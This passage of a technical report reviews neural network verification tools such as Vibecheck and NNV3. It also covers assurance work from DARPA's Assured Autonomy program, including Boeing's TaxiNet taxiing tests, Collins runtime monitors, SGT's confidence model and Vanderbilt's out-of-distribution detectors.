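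Vibecheck solved 98 percent as many instances as α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of work by researchers at several universities. It scored more than four times as many points as nnenum, the older verifier from Bak's own group. Better programming alone does not explain that gap, because nnenum entered only about half of the benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor.

Vibecheck had no incorrect results, which is meaningful evidence on the two benchmarks that test for soundness. It solved all 100 logic puzzles. On SoundnessBench it found 39 counterexamples, proved 14 properties and left seven instances unanswered. The tests could still have missed an error that produces a false proof only in unusual cases. That risk exists for every tool here, but it matters more when people may not have read much of the code.

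The result suggests that an expert can now program a competitive verifier quickly. Vanderbilt's group needed more than two years to get from its first preprint on neural networks to the 2020 paper on NNV, but much of that time went into developing the methods. Wehbe and Bak could start from published ones. Bak had also already built a verifier and helped to run the competition, and the AI agent could test its code on thousands of problems from the competition's public benchmarks. Defense grants had helped to pay for some of this earlier work, including star sets for neural networks.

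Proofs about ordinary software are also getting easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. If the method also works on verifiers, it could provide better evidence of Vibecheck's soundness than a competition can.

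### What NNV3 adds

NNV's developers have put much of their effort into covering more kinds of network. In their paper on NNV3, the 2026 version, Tumlin and colleagues describe star sets for video, three-dimensional medical scans and graph networks, which process data about connected things such as the parts of a power grid. NNV3 can also check whether a network's answer stays the same when its weights change slightly, as happens when engineers round them to fit a small computer. With changes to one layer about as large as the rounding error of 8-bit storage, NNV3 proved the answer stable for 69 of 100 images of digits, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

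The tests were small, and Tumlin and colleagues describe them as demonstrations of feasibility, not tests of scale. For video, they used ten four-frame clips of digits, and NNV3 proved seven stable.

NNV3 has a probabilistic mode for networks too large for star sets. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network and measures the model's errors on a random sample of inputs. It then enlarges the model's reachable set to allow for errors of that size. Tumlin and colleagues tried this on three of the 72 properties in a benchmark for TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. Using 9,230 samples and about two minutes for each property, NNV3 reported that all three held.

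This result is weaker than a proof. It means that, with at least 99.9 percent confidence, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9 percent chance of producing an output inside the computed set. If a camera took 30 pictures per second from that distribution, an output could fall outside the set up to about twice a minute, although such an output is not necessarily unsafe. The guarantee does not cover inputs that an adversary chooses, or a change in the weather that alters the distribution.

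Ordinary testing can give a similar assurance. About 6,900 random trials without a failure would show, with 99.9 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. NNV3's method also relies on sampling for its evidence, but it has the advantage of producing a set that the tool can check against a property or pass on to later steps of an analysis.

Tumlin and colleagues also compared NNV3 with a commercial verification library from MathWorks. On 40 collision-avoidance problems, NNV3's over-approximate mode proved 19 properties and the MathWorks library proved none. The library has a more precise method, but it accepts only one type of property, and these problems used another. On a small image classifier, both tools proved all the properties. NNV3 was faster for the smallest changes to the image but more than three times slower for the largest.

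NNV3 can't yet analyze attention layers, which let a network weigh the parts of its input against one another. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, depend on these layers. In the 2026 competition, NNV solved none of the 200 vision transformer instances, and n2v, a new Python version of NNV, solved 20. The transformers were tiny, with at most 76,000 parameters, and classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

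### What the benchmarks leave out

The competition measures little about vehicles in motion. Two benchmarks come close by building the equations of motion into the network. One tests whether every state in a safe set leads to another state in the set. If so, the system stays safe for any number of steps, provided the model of its motion is right. The other tests the stability of a quadrotor, but a small trained network replaces the quadrotor's physics. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the quadrotor benchmark's properties.

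Closed-loop verification has its own category in the yearly ARCH-COMP competition, with four tools and 12 problems in 2026. Sasaki et al. caution that compromises in choosing the problems may favor some tools. With so few participants, the category is a much weaker basis for ranking tools than VNN-COMP.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses data from a military system. Most concern images, and others cover databases, power grids, malware and chatbots. The collision-avoidance networks and the taxiing controller are the closest to defense work. The taxiing controller receives images from another neural network instead of a real camera.

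The properties are also very different from what a customer would specify. Many require a classifier's answer to stay the same when every pixel changes by a small amount, such as one shade in 255. Proving this for larger changes is still difficult, even for networks trained to make such proofs easier. One competition network classifies 57 percent of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer withstands changes of eight shades for only 35 percent of the test images. Other properties are meant to test the verifiers, and one benchmark uses randomly generated limits on the output.

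Part of the problem was the language for writing properties. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers put algorithms and tools first and neglected programming languages. Developers of Marabou, NNV and PyRAT helped write it. The competition's first format could not directly express a limit on the output that depends on the input. To test whether the taxiing controller stayed close to a simpler model, the benchmark's designers had to add connections that copied the network's inputs to its outputs. A format introduced in 2026 removes many of these restrictions.

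Even with a better language, someone still has to choose the numbers in a property. Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark with networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. One type of property limits how much the estimate may change when sensor readings shift by between 5 and 40 percent. A buyer would have to decide which of those shifts the network must tolerate in service and how much error in the estimate is acceptable.

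## Tests on Boeing's taxiing aircraft

Boeing required an aircraft taxiing without a pilot to stay within 1.5 meters of the runway centerline. Three teams in Assured Autonomy tried their methods on TaxiNet, the experimental system Boeing developed for this task. Researchers at Berkeley searched for conditions in which the system fails. Collins Aerospace built a safety system around it. SGT, a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, calculated from moment to moment the probability that the aircraft was close enough to the centerline.

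TaxiNet receives images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the nosewheel to the centerline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the runway). A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. The network is far larger than those in the closed-loop proofs described earlier. One version had about 100 layers, more than two million weights and 216,000 inputs (360 by 200 pixels in three colors). The most demanding of the racing car's controllers used 61 lidar rays as input.

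Boeing could run TaxiNet in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, or on a small test aircraft. Neema told Inside Defense that Boeing's testbeds included a modified Cessna. Nearly all the published numbers come from the simulator.

### What VerifAI found in simulation

VerifAI, Berkeley's toolkit, looks for failures by running many simulations, so it can find a failure but can't prove that none exists. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes its use on TaxiNet. Two of the paper's five authors worked at Boeing, but the company did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they had no hints about where the gaps in the training data were. They later trained their own copy of TaxiNet with Boeing's settings and repeated the experiments. The figures below are for that copy.

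The researchers described the possible conditions in Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random elements. Each run had a randomly chosen time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. and one of six cloud types, and a third of the runs had rain. The aircraft started somewhere along a 2,000-meter stretch of runway, within 8 meters of the centerline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. TaxiNet then steered for 30 seconds.

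Because many runs started outside the 1.5-meter limit, the researchers relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 meters of the line in the first ten seconds and stay there until the end. They wrote this in a formal logic that also gives each run a score, called its robustness. If y(t) is the distance from the centerline at time t, the score is

ρ = max over 0 ≤ s ≤ 10 of [ min over s ≤ t ≤ 30 of (1.5 − |y(t)|) ]

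A positive score means the run met the requirement, and the size of the score is the margin in meters. An aircraft that stays within 1 meter of the line from the eighth second on scores at least 0.5. One that ends up 5 meters from the line scores −3.5 or less. A search program can use the score to look for worse conditions, which it could not do with a plain pass or fail.

TaxiNet failed often enough that random sampling was sufficient to find failures. It met the requirement in 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9.1 percent the aircraft left the runway entirely. These rates do not predict how often TaxiNet would fail in service, since an aircraft that had been following the line would seldom be 8 meters away from it. But the researchers chose starting positions from which the aircraft could always get back in time.

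VerifAI stores the conditions and score of every run, so Fremont and colleagues could plot the scores against the conditions. TaxiNet worked well in the late morning and failed consistently in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed between about 1,350 and 1,500 meters along the runway, where typical scores fell to around −30. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there, and in the simulated images the crossing hides the centerline and the edge markings.

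At 2 p.m. TaxiNet did worse under a clear sky than under dark clouds, even though the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and then moves across it. They ran new simulations with no clouds, varying only the time of day, and repeated them with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Without shadows, the strong afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

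The researchers also reran the failed cases using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the fault was in the network, not the controller.

These failures are more informative than most of the verification competition's properties, which concern tiny changes to every pixel. A real aircraft will encounter shadows and runway crossings, and an engineer can address the failures they cause.

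### Retraining and its limits

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as before, but drew the images from their own scenario.

| Network | Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | random draws from the scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread | draws spaced evenly over the scenario | 83% | 0.6% |
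| Specialized | more images from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The failure rate fell from about 45 to 14 percent and no longer depended on time of day or clouds. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the researchers trained the new networks, unlike the original, on the same range of conditions used in the tests. A test at another airport would have shown how much of the gain carries over.

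The specialized network rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several meters there. It did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. When the researchers gave the generic network 20 percent more images of the crossing and continued training, its success rate dropped from 82 to 73 percent. Adding the same number of images from the general scenario instead raised it to 85 percent. Even when engineers know exactly where a network fails, adding examples of the failure may not fix it.

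VerifAI can also automatically find conditions that cause a network to fail. In about 1,200 runs of the generic network, it gradually shifted its sampling toward such conditions. By the end, 95 percent of its samples started between 1,200 and 1,600 meters along the runway, around the crossing, and nearly all the rest were in the first 200 meters.

Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14 percent failure rate is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system" and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody meant to deploy. The paper has the word "formal" in its title, and its scenario and requirement are formal, but its evidence about TaxiNet consists of simulated runs rather than a proof.

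### The Collins safety system

Collins accepted that the network would sometimes be wrong and tried to prevent its errors from causing harm. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) explains that assurance means showing that a system works and does nothing unexpected. Because engineers cannot trace a network's code to requirements, Collins used runtime assurance with four monitors.

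| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | adds up GPS velocity to find the sideways position | first choice |
| Computer vision | finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns | when GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | adds up measured acceleration, starting from the last good position | when neither of the above is available |
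| Network confidence | checks whether the camera image resembles the training images | to let the aircraft recover after it has slowed or stopped |

A program called the monitor selector continually picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. The inertial monitor ranks last because its errors grow quickly. If the sensor is off by 0.05 meters per second squared, the estimated position is wrong by 2.5 meters after ten seconds, which exceeds Boeing's limit.

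A second program, the contingency manager, predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked now, and orders it to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down is useful because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If the brakes reduce speed by 2 meters per second every second, an aircraft moving at 8 meters per second needs 16 meters to stop, and drifts about 2.8 meters sideways in that distance if it is pointing 10 degrees away from the line. At half the speed, it needs 4 meters and drifts about 0.7 meters. The lower speed also gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

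Cofer's team tested the design with deliberately badly trained networks. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace describes the fault in its Phase 1 demonstration as a simulated defect and shows the runs on video. These tests demonstrate chosen cases, and Cofer reported no failure rate with or without the monitors, so nobody can compare the improvement with the one Berkeley achieved by retraining.

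Collins did prove that two programs, the monitor selector and the contingency manager, meet their formal specifications. Its engineers wrote the specifications, and software generated each program together with its proof. The engineers also gave every component a contract, which states what the component guarantees as long as its inputs satisfy certain assumptions. A tool called AGREE checks that the contracts together imply the requirement for the whole system.

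The proof depends on the contracts' assumptions but does not verify them. If the GPS monitor's contract specifies an error of at most half a meter and the real error is 3 meters, the generated programs will follow their specifications, but the aircraft may still leave the runway. Some faults could also affect several components at once. The computer vision monitor and the network both rely on the same painted line, so both could lose it at a runway crossing. A GPS monitor would not have this problem, but an aircraft with GPS accurate to half a meter would have little need for a camera to stay on the runway.

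Cofer asked whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because an aircraft on the ground can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe action.

### A running estimate of confidence

The third team, from SGT, wanted a number that a computer could recalculate while the aircraft moved. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai use a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that carries its conclusions forward from one moment to the next. This model is separate from the neural network and smaller than it. They set the limit at 2 meters from the centerline, following objectives their industrial partners had developed with professional pilots.

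The model divides the width of the runway into nine intervals and gives each a probability of containing the aircraft. At every step it combines four kinds of evidence: the probabilities from the step before, the neural network's last estimates of position and heading, the current image, and a detector that flags unusual images. Seven of the nine intervals lie within the 2-meter limit, so the confidence that the aircraft is where it should be is

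Pr(|y| < 2) = sum of the probabilities of the seven middle intervals

In one example this came to about 95 percent. The model can also run forward two seconds without new evidence, in six steps of a third of a second each. The researchers chose two seconds because an aircraft that has crossed the 2-meter limit needs about that long to leave the runway.

The safety claim was considered to have failed if the probability of being outside the limit reached 30 percent. A simple set of rules then determined whether the aircraft would continue, slow down or stop. The threshold came from engineering judgment. A lower one would stop the aircraft too often, and a higher one would let it get too close to the edge.

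Asaadi and colleagues tested whether the model detected when the aircraft was actually outside the limit, and compared its results with those from using TaxiNet's estimates directly. They tested two versions of TaxiNet in simulated conditions that were new to both TaxiNet and the model.

| TaxiNet trained on | Test conditions | TaxiNet: safe positions recognized | TaxiNet: violations caught | Model: safe positions recognized | Model: violations caught |
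|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 83% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 100% | 1% | 80% | 99% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 100% | 20% | 98% | 80% |

In the fourth row, a network trained only on clear weather was tested under an overcast sky. It almost always reported that the aircraft was within the limit, and missed 99 percent of the violations. The model caught 99 percent of them but also raised false alarms for one in five safe positions.

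The model interprets images with 280 decision trees, which the researchers trained on labeled pictures. They used about 37,000 image samples for the model as a whole. The model is therefore partly a learning-enabled component that checks another one, so it needs assurance too. Asaadi and colleagues called their validation "admittedly not exhaustive" and left the reliability of the model's software to later work. The simulations used clear and overcast weather between 7:30 a.m. and 2 p.m. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), the team's earlier paper on the same aircraft, had listed night, rain, low visibility and crosswinds among the conditions the aircraft would have to handle.

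The alarm rule may also have a flaw. The researchers designed the model so that unfamiliar evidence leads to a uniform distribution, which expresses complete uncertainty. If this means equal probabilities for the nine intervals, the two outer ones together have a probability of 2/9, or about 22 percent. That is below the 30 percent threshold, so complete uncertainty about the aircraft's position would not trigger an alarm.

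### From a number to an assurance case

The 2020 paper left open how such numbers would change the assurance case. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) addressed this question in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* by separating updates during a mission from updates between missions.

During a mission, a computer colors the claims in the safety argument. Each piece of conditional evidence has a test attached, such as whether a monitor's signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. The test result turns the claim that depends on that evidence green, orange or red, and the colors of lower claims determine the colors of those above them. A claim is green only if all the claims below it are green. Under the strict rules, one red claim turns the claim above it red. A tool called AdvoCATE displays the colors, and Collins could export its own safety argument to it.

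Between missions, the researchers update the estimated frequency of dangerous events. Suppose that a certain event occurred m times in N simulated runs, so that its estimated probability is p = m/N. In the next k runs it should occur about kp times. If it occurs no more often than that, rounded to the nearest whole number, the estimate stands. If it occurs n times and n is larger, the new estimate is

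p′ = (m + n)/(N + k)

With 5 events in 1,000 runs, the estimated probability of an event per run, p, is 0.005, so the next 200 runs should contain about one event. If they contain four, the estimate rises to 9/1,200, or 0.0075. The team then recalculates the risk of an accident. If that risk exceeds the level the safety case allows, the aircraft stops operating until engineers change the design.

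The rule is conservative. When one event is expected per batch, two or more will occur by chance in about a quarter of batches, and each time the estimate goes up. The estimate doesn't come down after a good batch. The rule also reacts slowly to rare events. An accident expected once in a million runs will probably not appear in any batch a research team can run, so the update works only for the more frequent events that lead up to accidents.

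Denney and colleagues showed that the confidence display reacted to a crossing with no centerline, an obscured line and shadows. Fremont and colleagues had already found two of these problems in the simulator.

### What the real aircraft did

The Berkeley, Collins and SGT teams also worked with Boeing on a live aircraft at the end of the first phase. DARPA reports that the teams' software detected an obstacle on the runway during taxiing and steered the aircraft around it. When the researchers added noise to the camera feed or blocked it, the software detected this and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The work included an "eyes-closed" safety program, which detects abnormal inputs and selects a safe response.

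According to DARPA, the exercise showed that the technologies could "provably" improve safety. It showed that the parts work together on real hardware, which is useful and often difficult to achieve. But DARPA gives no number of runs, and a few successes are weak evidence of how often a system fails. Even ten successes in ten runs would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. Neema said that important work remained before the technologies could be deployed.

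In the second phase, an aircraft in flight had to keep a safe distance from another, known as the intruder, and then return to its route. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network that Boeing trained for this task with DARPA funding. The network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and takes eight numbers as input, such as the intruder's distance, direction and speed, instead of a camera image.

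The network learned by trial and error over about a million encounters in a simplified two-dimensional simulation. It lost 100 points for coming within 1,000 meters of the intruder and 10 for failing to return to its route, and gained 100 for both keeping its distance and returning. So that a real aircraft could fly the plans, the researchers limited the simulated one to turning at 3 degrees per second, although the real one can turn at 5. In use, the system takes less than 60 milliseconds to turn the network's decisions into 20 waypoints covering 400 seconds of flight.

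The system succeeded in 98 percent of more than 10,000 random simulated encounters. Most failures began with the two aircraft already too close together. The tests assumed a single intruder that never changes course and whose position is known perfectly. Osipychev and colleagues considered the 2 percent failure rate too high for the system to work without a separate safety layer.

Boeing demonstrated the system on a Cessna 208 Caravan near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021. Collins supplied the safety layer. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines how it works. Because an aircraft in flight cannot stop, a conventional backup planner also generates a route. The safety layer predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks which of the two plans keeps them far enough apart, and selects one. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network, as in the taxiing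 tests, and a moving storm to avoid. Osipychev and colleagues leave the flight data to a separate paper and cite a 2022 conference paper by Cofer's team on the flight test and its safety layer.

Boeing's collision-avoidance network was also small enough for Marabou to analyze. Marabou confirmed that when both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 meters apart, the network always turns away from the intruder. It also found a case in which the network does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Both results apply only to the network, but the second is a specific defect that could not have been identified from the 98 percent success rate.

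In 2020, Cofer listed landing and takeoff as the next problems. By 2023, Denney and colleagues were using a camera-guided landing as an example for their assurance case. They were defining measures such as the number of short landings per 10,000, but had no landing data to report.

### Proofs with something in place of the camera

None of this work proves that TaxiNet keeps an aircraft on the runway. Collins proved that its switching programs meet their specifications, and Marabou analyzed a network that has no camera. Since no equation describes the camera's images, researchers who want a closed-loop proof have replaced the camera with something simpler.

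In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford trained a second neural network on simulator images to produce a picture of the runway for any position and heading. A few additional inputs represent other variation in the scene. The researchers joined this generator to the taxiing network to form one larger network, whose inputs are a handful of numbers instead of all the pixels. Existing verifiers can then calculate which steering commands are possible from each region of the runway.

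The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. If the generator was trained on images without aircraft shadows, it will not produce images with them, and the proof will not cover clear afternoons, when such shadows appear. Katz and colleagues also had to use small, coarse images to keep the calculation manageable.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analyze only the controller and the aircraft's motion, leaving out the camera and the network. They calculate which sequences of position estimates would keep the aircraft safe. First they check that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct, which exposes any errors in the controller. Then they work backward from the unsafe states to find the estimates that lead to them.

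In a simplified example, the runway has three lanes and the aircraft starts in the center one. When the network outputs "left", the controller moves the aircraft one lane to the right. When it outputs "right", the controller moves the aircraft one lane to the left, and "center" leaves it where it is. If the first two outputs are both "left", the aircraft goes off the right-hand edge. It stays on the runway exactly when the numbers of "left" and "right" outputs never differ by more than one.

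Păsăreanu and colleagues call this condition the weakest assumption. Any network that satisfies it, whatever its size, is safe in this model, and the condition forbids nothing harmless. A monitor can check it during operation by counting reports, without knowing the aircraft's true position. In a more realistic model, one command can lead to several positions. The method then forbids every sequence of reports after which the aircraft might be off the runway, so the monitor becomes stricter and raises more false alarms. The researchers used the network's measured errors to estimate how often it would violate the assumption.

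They consider it infeasible to prove that the network and camera always satisfy the assumption. The guarantee therefore depends on the monitor, on the aircraft having a safe response to an alarm, and, like every closed-loop proof, on the model of the aircraft's motion. Because this approach does not require predicting what the camera will record, it is the more robust of the two on a runway with unexpected shadows.

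In the 2024 keynote *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu also described replacing perception with a probabilistic model. Such a model can use test images to estimate how often the network reports each position when the aircraft is at another. The result is a probability that the aircraft will leave the runway, rather than a guarantee that it will not. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) likewise combines statistics with monitors for a similar camera-based system.

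Probabilities of this kind can be far too optimistic if the model treats errors in successive images as independent. Suppose the network misreads 1 image in 100, and two misreadings in a row take the aircraft off the runway. If the errors are independent, any two successive images have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing this. But the Berkeley simulations showed that TaxiNet's errors cluster at runway crossings and in certain light. If a shadow causes one misreading, it will probably cause the next one too, so the chance could be close to 1 in 100.

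## Tests on an Army ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle

Much less has been published about the program's other two testbeds, an Army ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle, than about Boeing's aircraft. DARPA's article on the first phase is the only detailed account of the physical tests, and it contains no measurements. Nearly all the figures the researchers published for their methods come from simulators.

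### HRL's tests on the MRZR

HRL Laboratories and the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center tested HRL's Expressive Assurance Case Toolkit (ExACT) on a self-driving Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle that US troops use to move people and supplies. When HRL joined the program, it said in *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* that the tools would enable verification that "any autonomous vehicle's guidance algorithms are correct and safe", but the test was much narrower.

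Neural networks are hard to reason about directly, so HRL used mathematical models of the LECs and proved safety properties of those models, with a computer checking the proofs. The proofs apply to the vehicle only while the LECs behave like their models, so HRL added a monitor that measures how far the running system departs from the models.

Suppose that, under the model, a distance estimate is off by at most half a meter. The vehicle rolls 2 meters toward a rock, but the estimated distance falls by only 0.5 meters. If both estimates were within that limit, the change between them would be off by at most 1 meter, but it is off by 1.5. The monitor can therefore detect that the model no longer holds without having the correct distance for comparison.

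According to DARPA, HRL first used its tools to find situations in which an LEC might behave unexpectedly. It then simulated those situations to confirm that they would lead to unsafe behavior. Simulation is useful here because a mathematical model can predict failures that the real software would never produce. Finally, HRL and the Army center installed the toolkit and the LECs on the MRZR, which had to follow a planned path and steer around obstacles.

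The LEC in this test performed ground segmentation, which means sorting lidar points into "ground" and "non-ground". If it labels a rock as ground, the vehicle may drive into the rock, and if it labels ground as non-ground, the vehicle swerves or stops unnecessarily. A simple program that assumes the ground is flat and treats anything more than 20 centimeters above it as an obstacle fails on hills. On a 10-degree slope, the ground 5 meters ahead is almost 90 centimeters higher than under the wheels.

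DARPA reports that HRL's method satisfied "mathematical correctness properties" and performed significantly better than a baseline system, but it does not name the baseline, state the properties or give the size of the improvement. The properties could be as strong as a guarantee that the LEC never labels a tall object as ground, or as weak as a guarantee that every point gets exactly one label. HRL Laboratories' own announcement of the MRZR test gives no figures either. HigherGov estimates that HRL's contract paid for about 11 full-time jobs, so the company probably did much more than these short accounts describe.

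### Inspecting the seafloor

Northrop Grumman's undersea vehicle had to inspect infrastructure on the seafloor without a map of the area. Neema said that missions take longer underwater and that navigation, sensing and communication are harder there. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still uses the vehicle as a case study and describes its task as following a cable or pipe.

DARPA says the learned software significantly reduced the time and energy the vehicle needed. The vehicle could work from basic guidance instead of detailed instructions, it did in one mission what would normally take several, and its data needed less human analysis. These are good reasons to want learned software on such a vehicle, but they don't show that the vehicle was safe. DARPA doesn't give the number of runs, the failure rate or the amount of time saved.

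DARPA planned to use the second phase to scale up the tools, cover more hazards and make the vehicles cope better with changes in their surroundings. Neither DARPA nor the contractors appear to have published results from later tests of the MRZR or the undersea vehicle. The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a summary of the program, mentions software, workshops and publications but no vehicle results. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) cites a final technical report that AFRL issued in 2023 on QUASAR, a project on quantifiable assurance cases. Judging by its title, that report is closer to SGT's work on Boeing's aircraft than to these vehicle tests.

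### From training data to an assurance case

Vanderbilt's main product for the undersea vehicle was the ALC (Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-physical systems) toolchain, a set of connected programs for building and checking systems with learned components. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, shows how engineers use it.

The engineers start with a diagram of the vehicle's hardware and software, and the toolchain uses it to generate the outline of the code. They then choose a mission, an environment and a range of settings to vary. The toolchain runs the simulations, saves the data and uses it to train a network. It also trains a monitor to recognize inputs unlike the training data.

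Next, the engineers test the network in new simulations. For the undersea vehicle, they measured how far it strayed from the ideal path and whether the pipe stayed in the camera's view. They can also run NNV, which is part of the toolchain, to prove properties of the network.

The last step is to build the assurance case as a diagram. According to *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), engineers can link parts of the diagram to design models, test results and proofs. They can also decide how claims combine, for example by requiring that any two of three claims hold.

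The toolchain also records which data, settings and earlier networks went into each result, so engineers can repeat any step. After retraining a network, they can use these records to find and regenerate the evidence that depended on the old version. They still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. For example, 50 successful simulations support a claim about how the vehicle performs at sea only if the simulator resembles the sea.

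Vanderbilt University's project page *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* gives 60 minutes as an example of an acceptable time for a proof about a large network such as VGG16. Karsai and colleagues met this target with a 574-second proof, but it covered only changes made by adding to an image a fixed noise pattern multiplied by at most 0.00000002.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

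*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes how Vanderbilt's monitor works and tests it on a simulated car instead of the undersea vehicle. One network used camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and another used that estimate to brake. The first network was trained on 8,160 images with little or no rain, and its average error was about half a meter. In one run with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 meters and the car crashed.

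The monitor begins with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It rebuilds images badly if they don't resemble its training images, so the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, measures how unusual an image is.

Karsai reports in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* that an ordinary autoencoder did not give robust results. Cai and Koutsoukos used a variational autoencoder, which can rebuild the same image in several slightly different ways. In their main examples, it made ten versions of each image, each with its own error.

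An error means little until there is something to compare it with, so the researchers collected another 2,040 images under the training conditions. They used these calibration images to turn each error into a p-value:

p = (number of calibration images with an error at least as large) / 2,040

If 20 calibration images have errors at least that large, p is about 0.01. This method is called conformal prediction. For familiar inputs, p should fall below 0.01 about once in a hundred images. The camera took 20 images per second, so an alarm set at that threshold would go off falsely about every five seconds, which is too often.

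The monitor therefore combines the p-values into a single number, called a martingale. It multiplies together one factor for each p-value:

factor = ε p^(ε−1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.25 gives a factor of 1, a p-value of 0.01 gives 5, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. If p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is exactly 1, as in a fair bet. The product becomes very large only if many p-values are small. Since no single ε is best for every case, the monitor averages the product over all values from 0 to 1:

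M = ∫₀¹ [ε p₁^(ε−1) × … × ε p₁₀^(ε−1)] dε

Ten p-values of 0.5 give M ≈ 0.2, while ten of 0.01 give about 180 million.

To avoid an alarm over a single odd image, the monitor keeps a running score S. Each new image adds the logarithm of M minus a constant δ, and S cannot fall below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. In one setting, δ was 6 and τ was 156. If all ten p-values are 0.01, the natural logarithm of M is about 19, so each image adds about 13 to the score and the alarm sounds after 12 images, or 0.6 seconds. If only one image is that unusual, two ordinary images are enough to bring the score back to zero.

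Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a faster version called SVDD (support vector data description). Its network maps familiar images close to a central point, so an image's distance from that point shows how unusual it is. This version computes only one p-value per image and combines the p-values from the last 5, 10 or 20 images.

### False alarms, delay and running time

The researchers ran 200 simulated braking episodes. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 of them and became heavier in the other 92. For each version, the table shows the setting with the fewest false alarms.

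| Version | False alarms | Missed cases | Average delay (seconds) | Median time per image (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5 reconstructions | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.99 | 18.7 |
| Autoencoder, 10 reconstructions | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.93 | 37.4 |
| Autoencoder, 20 reconstructions | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.92 | 75.2 |
| SVDD, last 5 images | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 1.04 | 2.2 |
| SVDD, last 10 images | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
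| SVDD, last 20 images | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 | 2.2 |

SVDD was fast enough for real-time use, since it ran faster than the network it monitored (3.9 milliseconds). The autoencoder with 20 reconstructions could not keep up with the images, which arrived every 50 milliseconds, even on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics processor. Cai and Koutsoukos nevertheless concluded that both versions are fast enough.

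The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the test was short. The researchers describe one normal episode, which lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 normal episodes add up to about 13 minutes of driving. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one false alarm every four minutes, which would be a serious problem on an undersea mission lasting hours. The results may also be too favorable, because the researchers searched for alarm settings that worked well and mention no separate episodes for this tuning.

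A one-second delay matters more on a road than underwater, because a car at the speeds in the test travels about 26 meters in that time, while a slow undersea vehicle might move only a meter or two.

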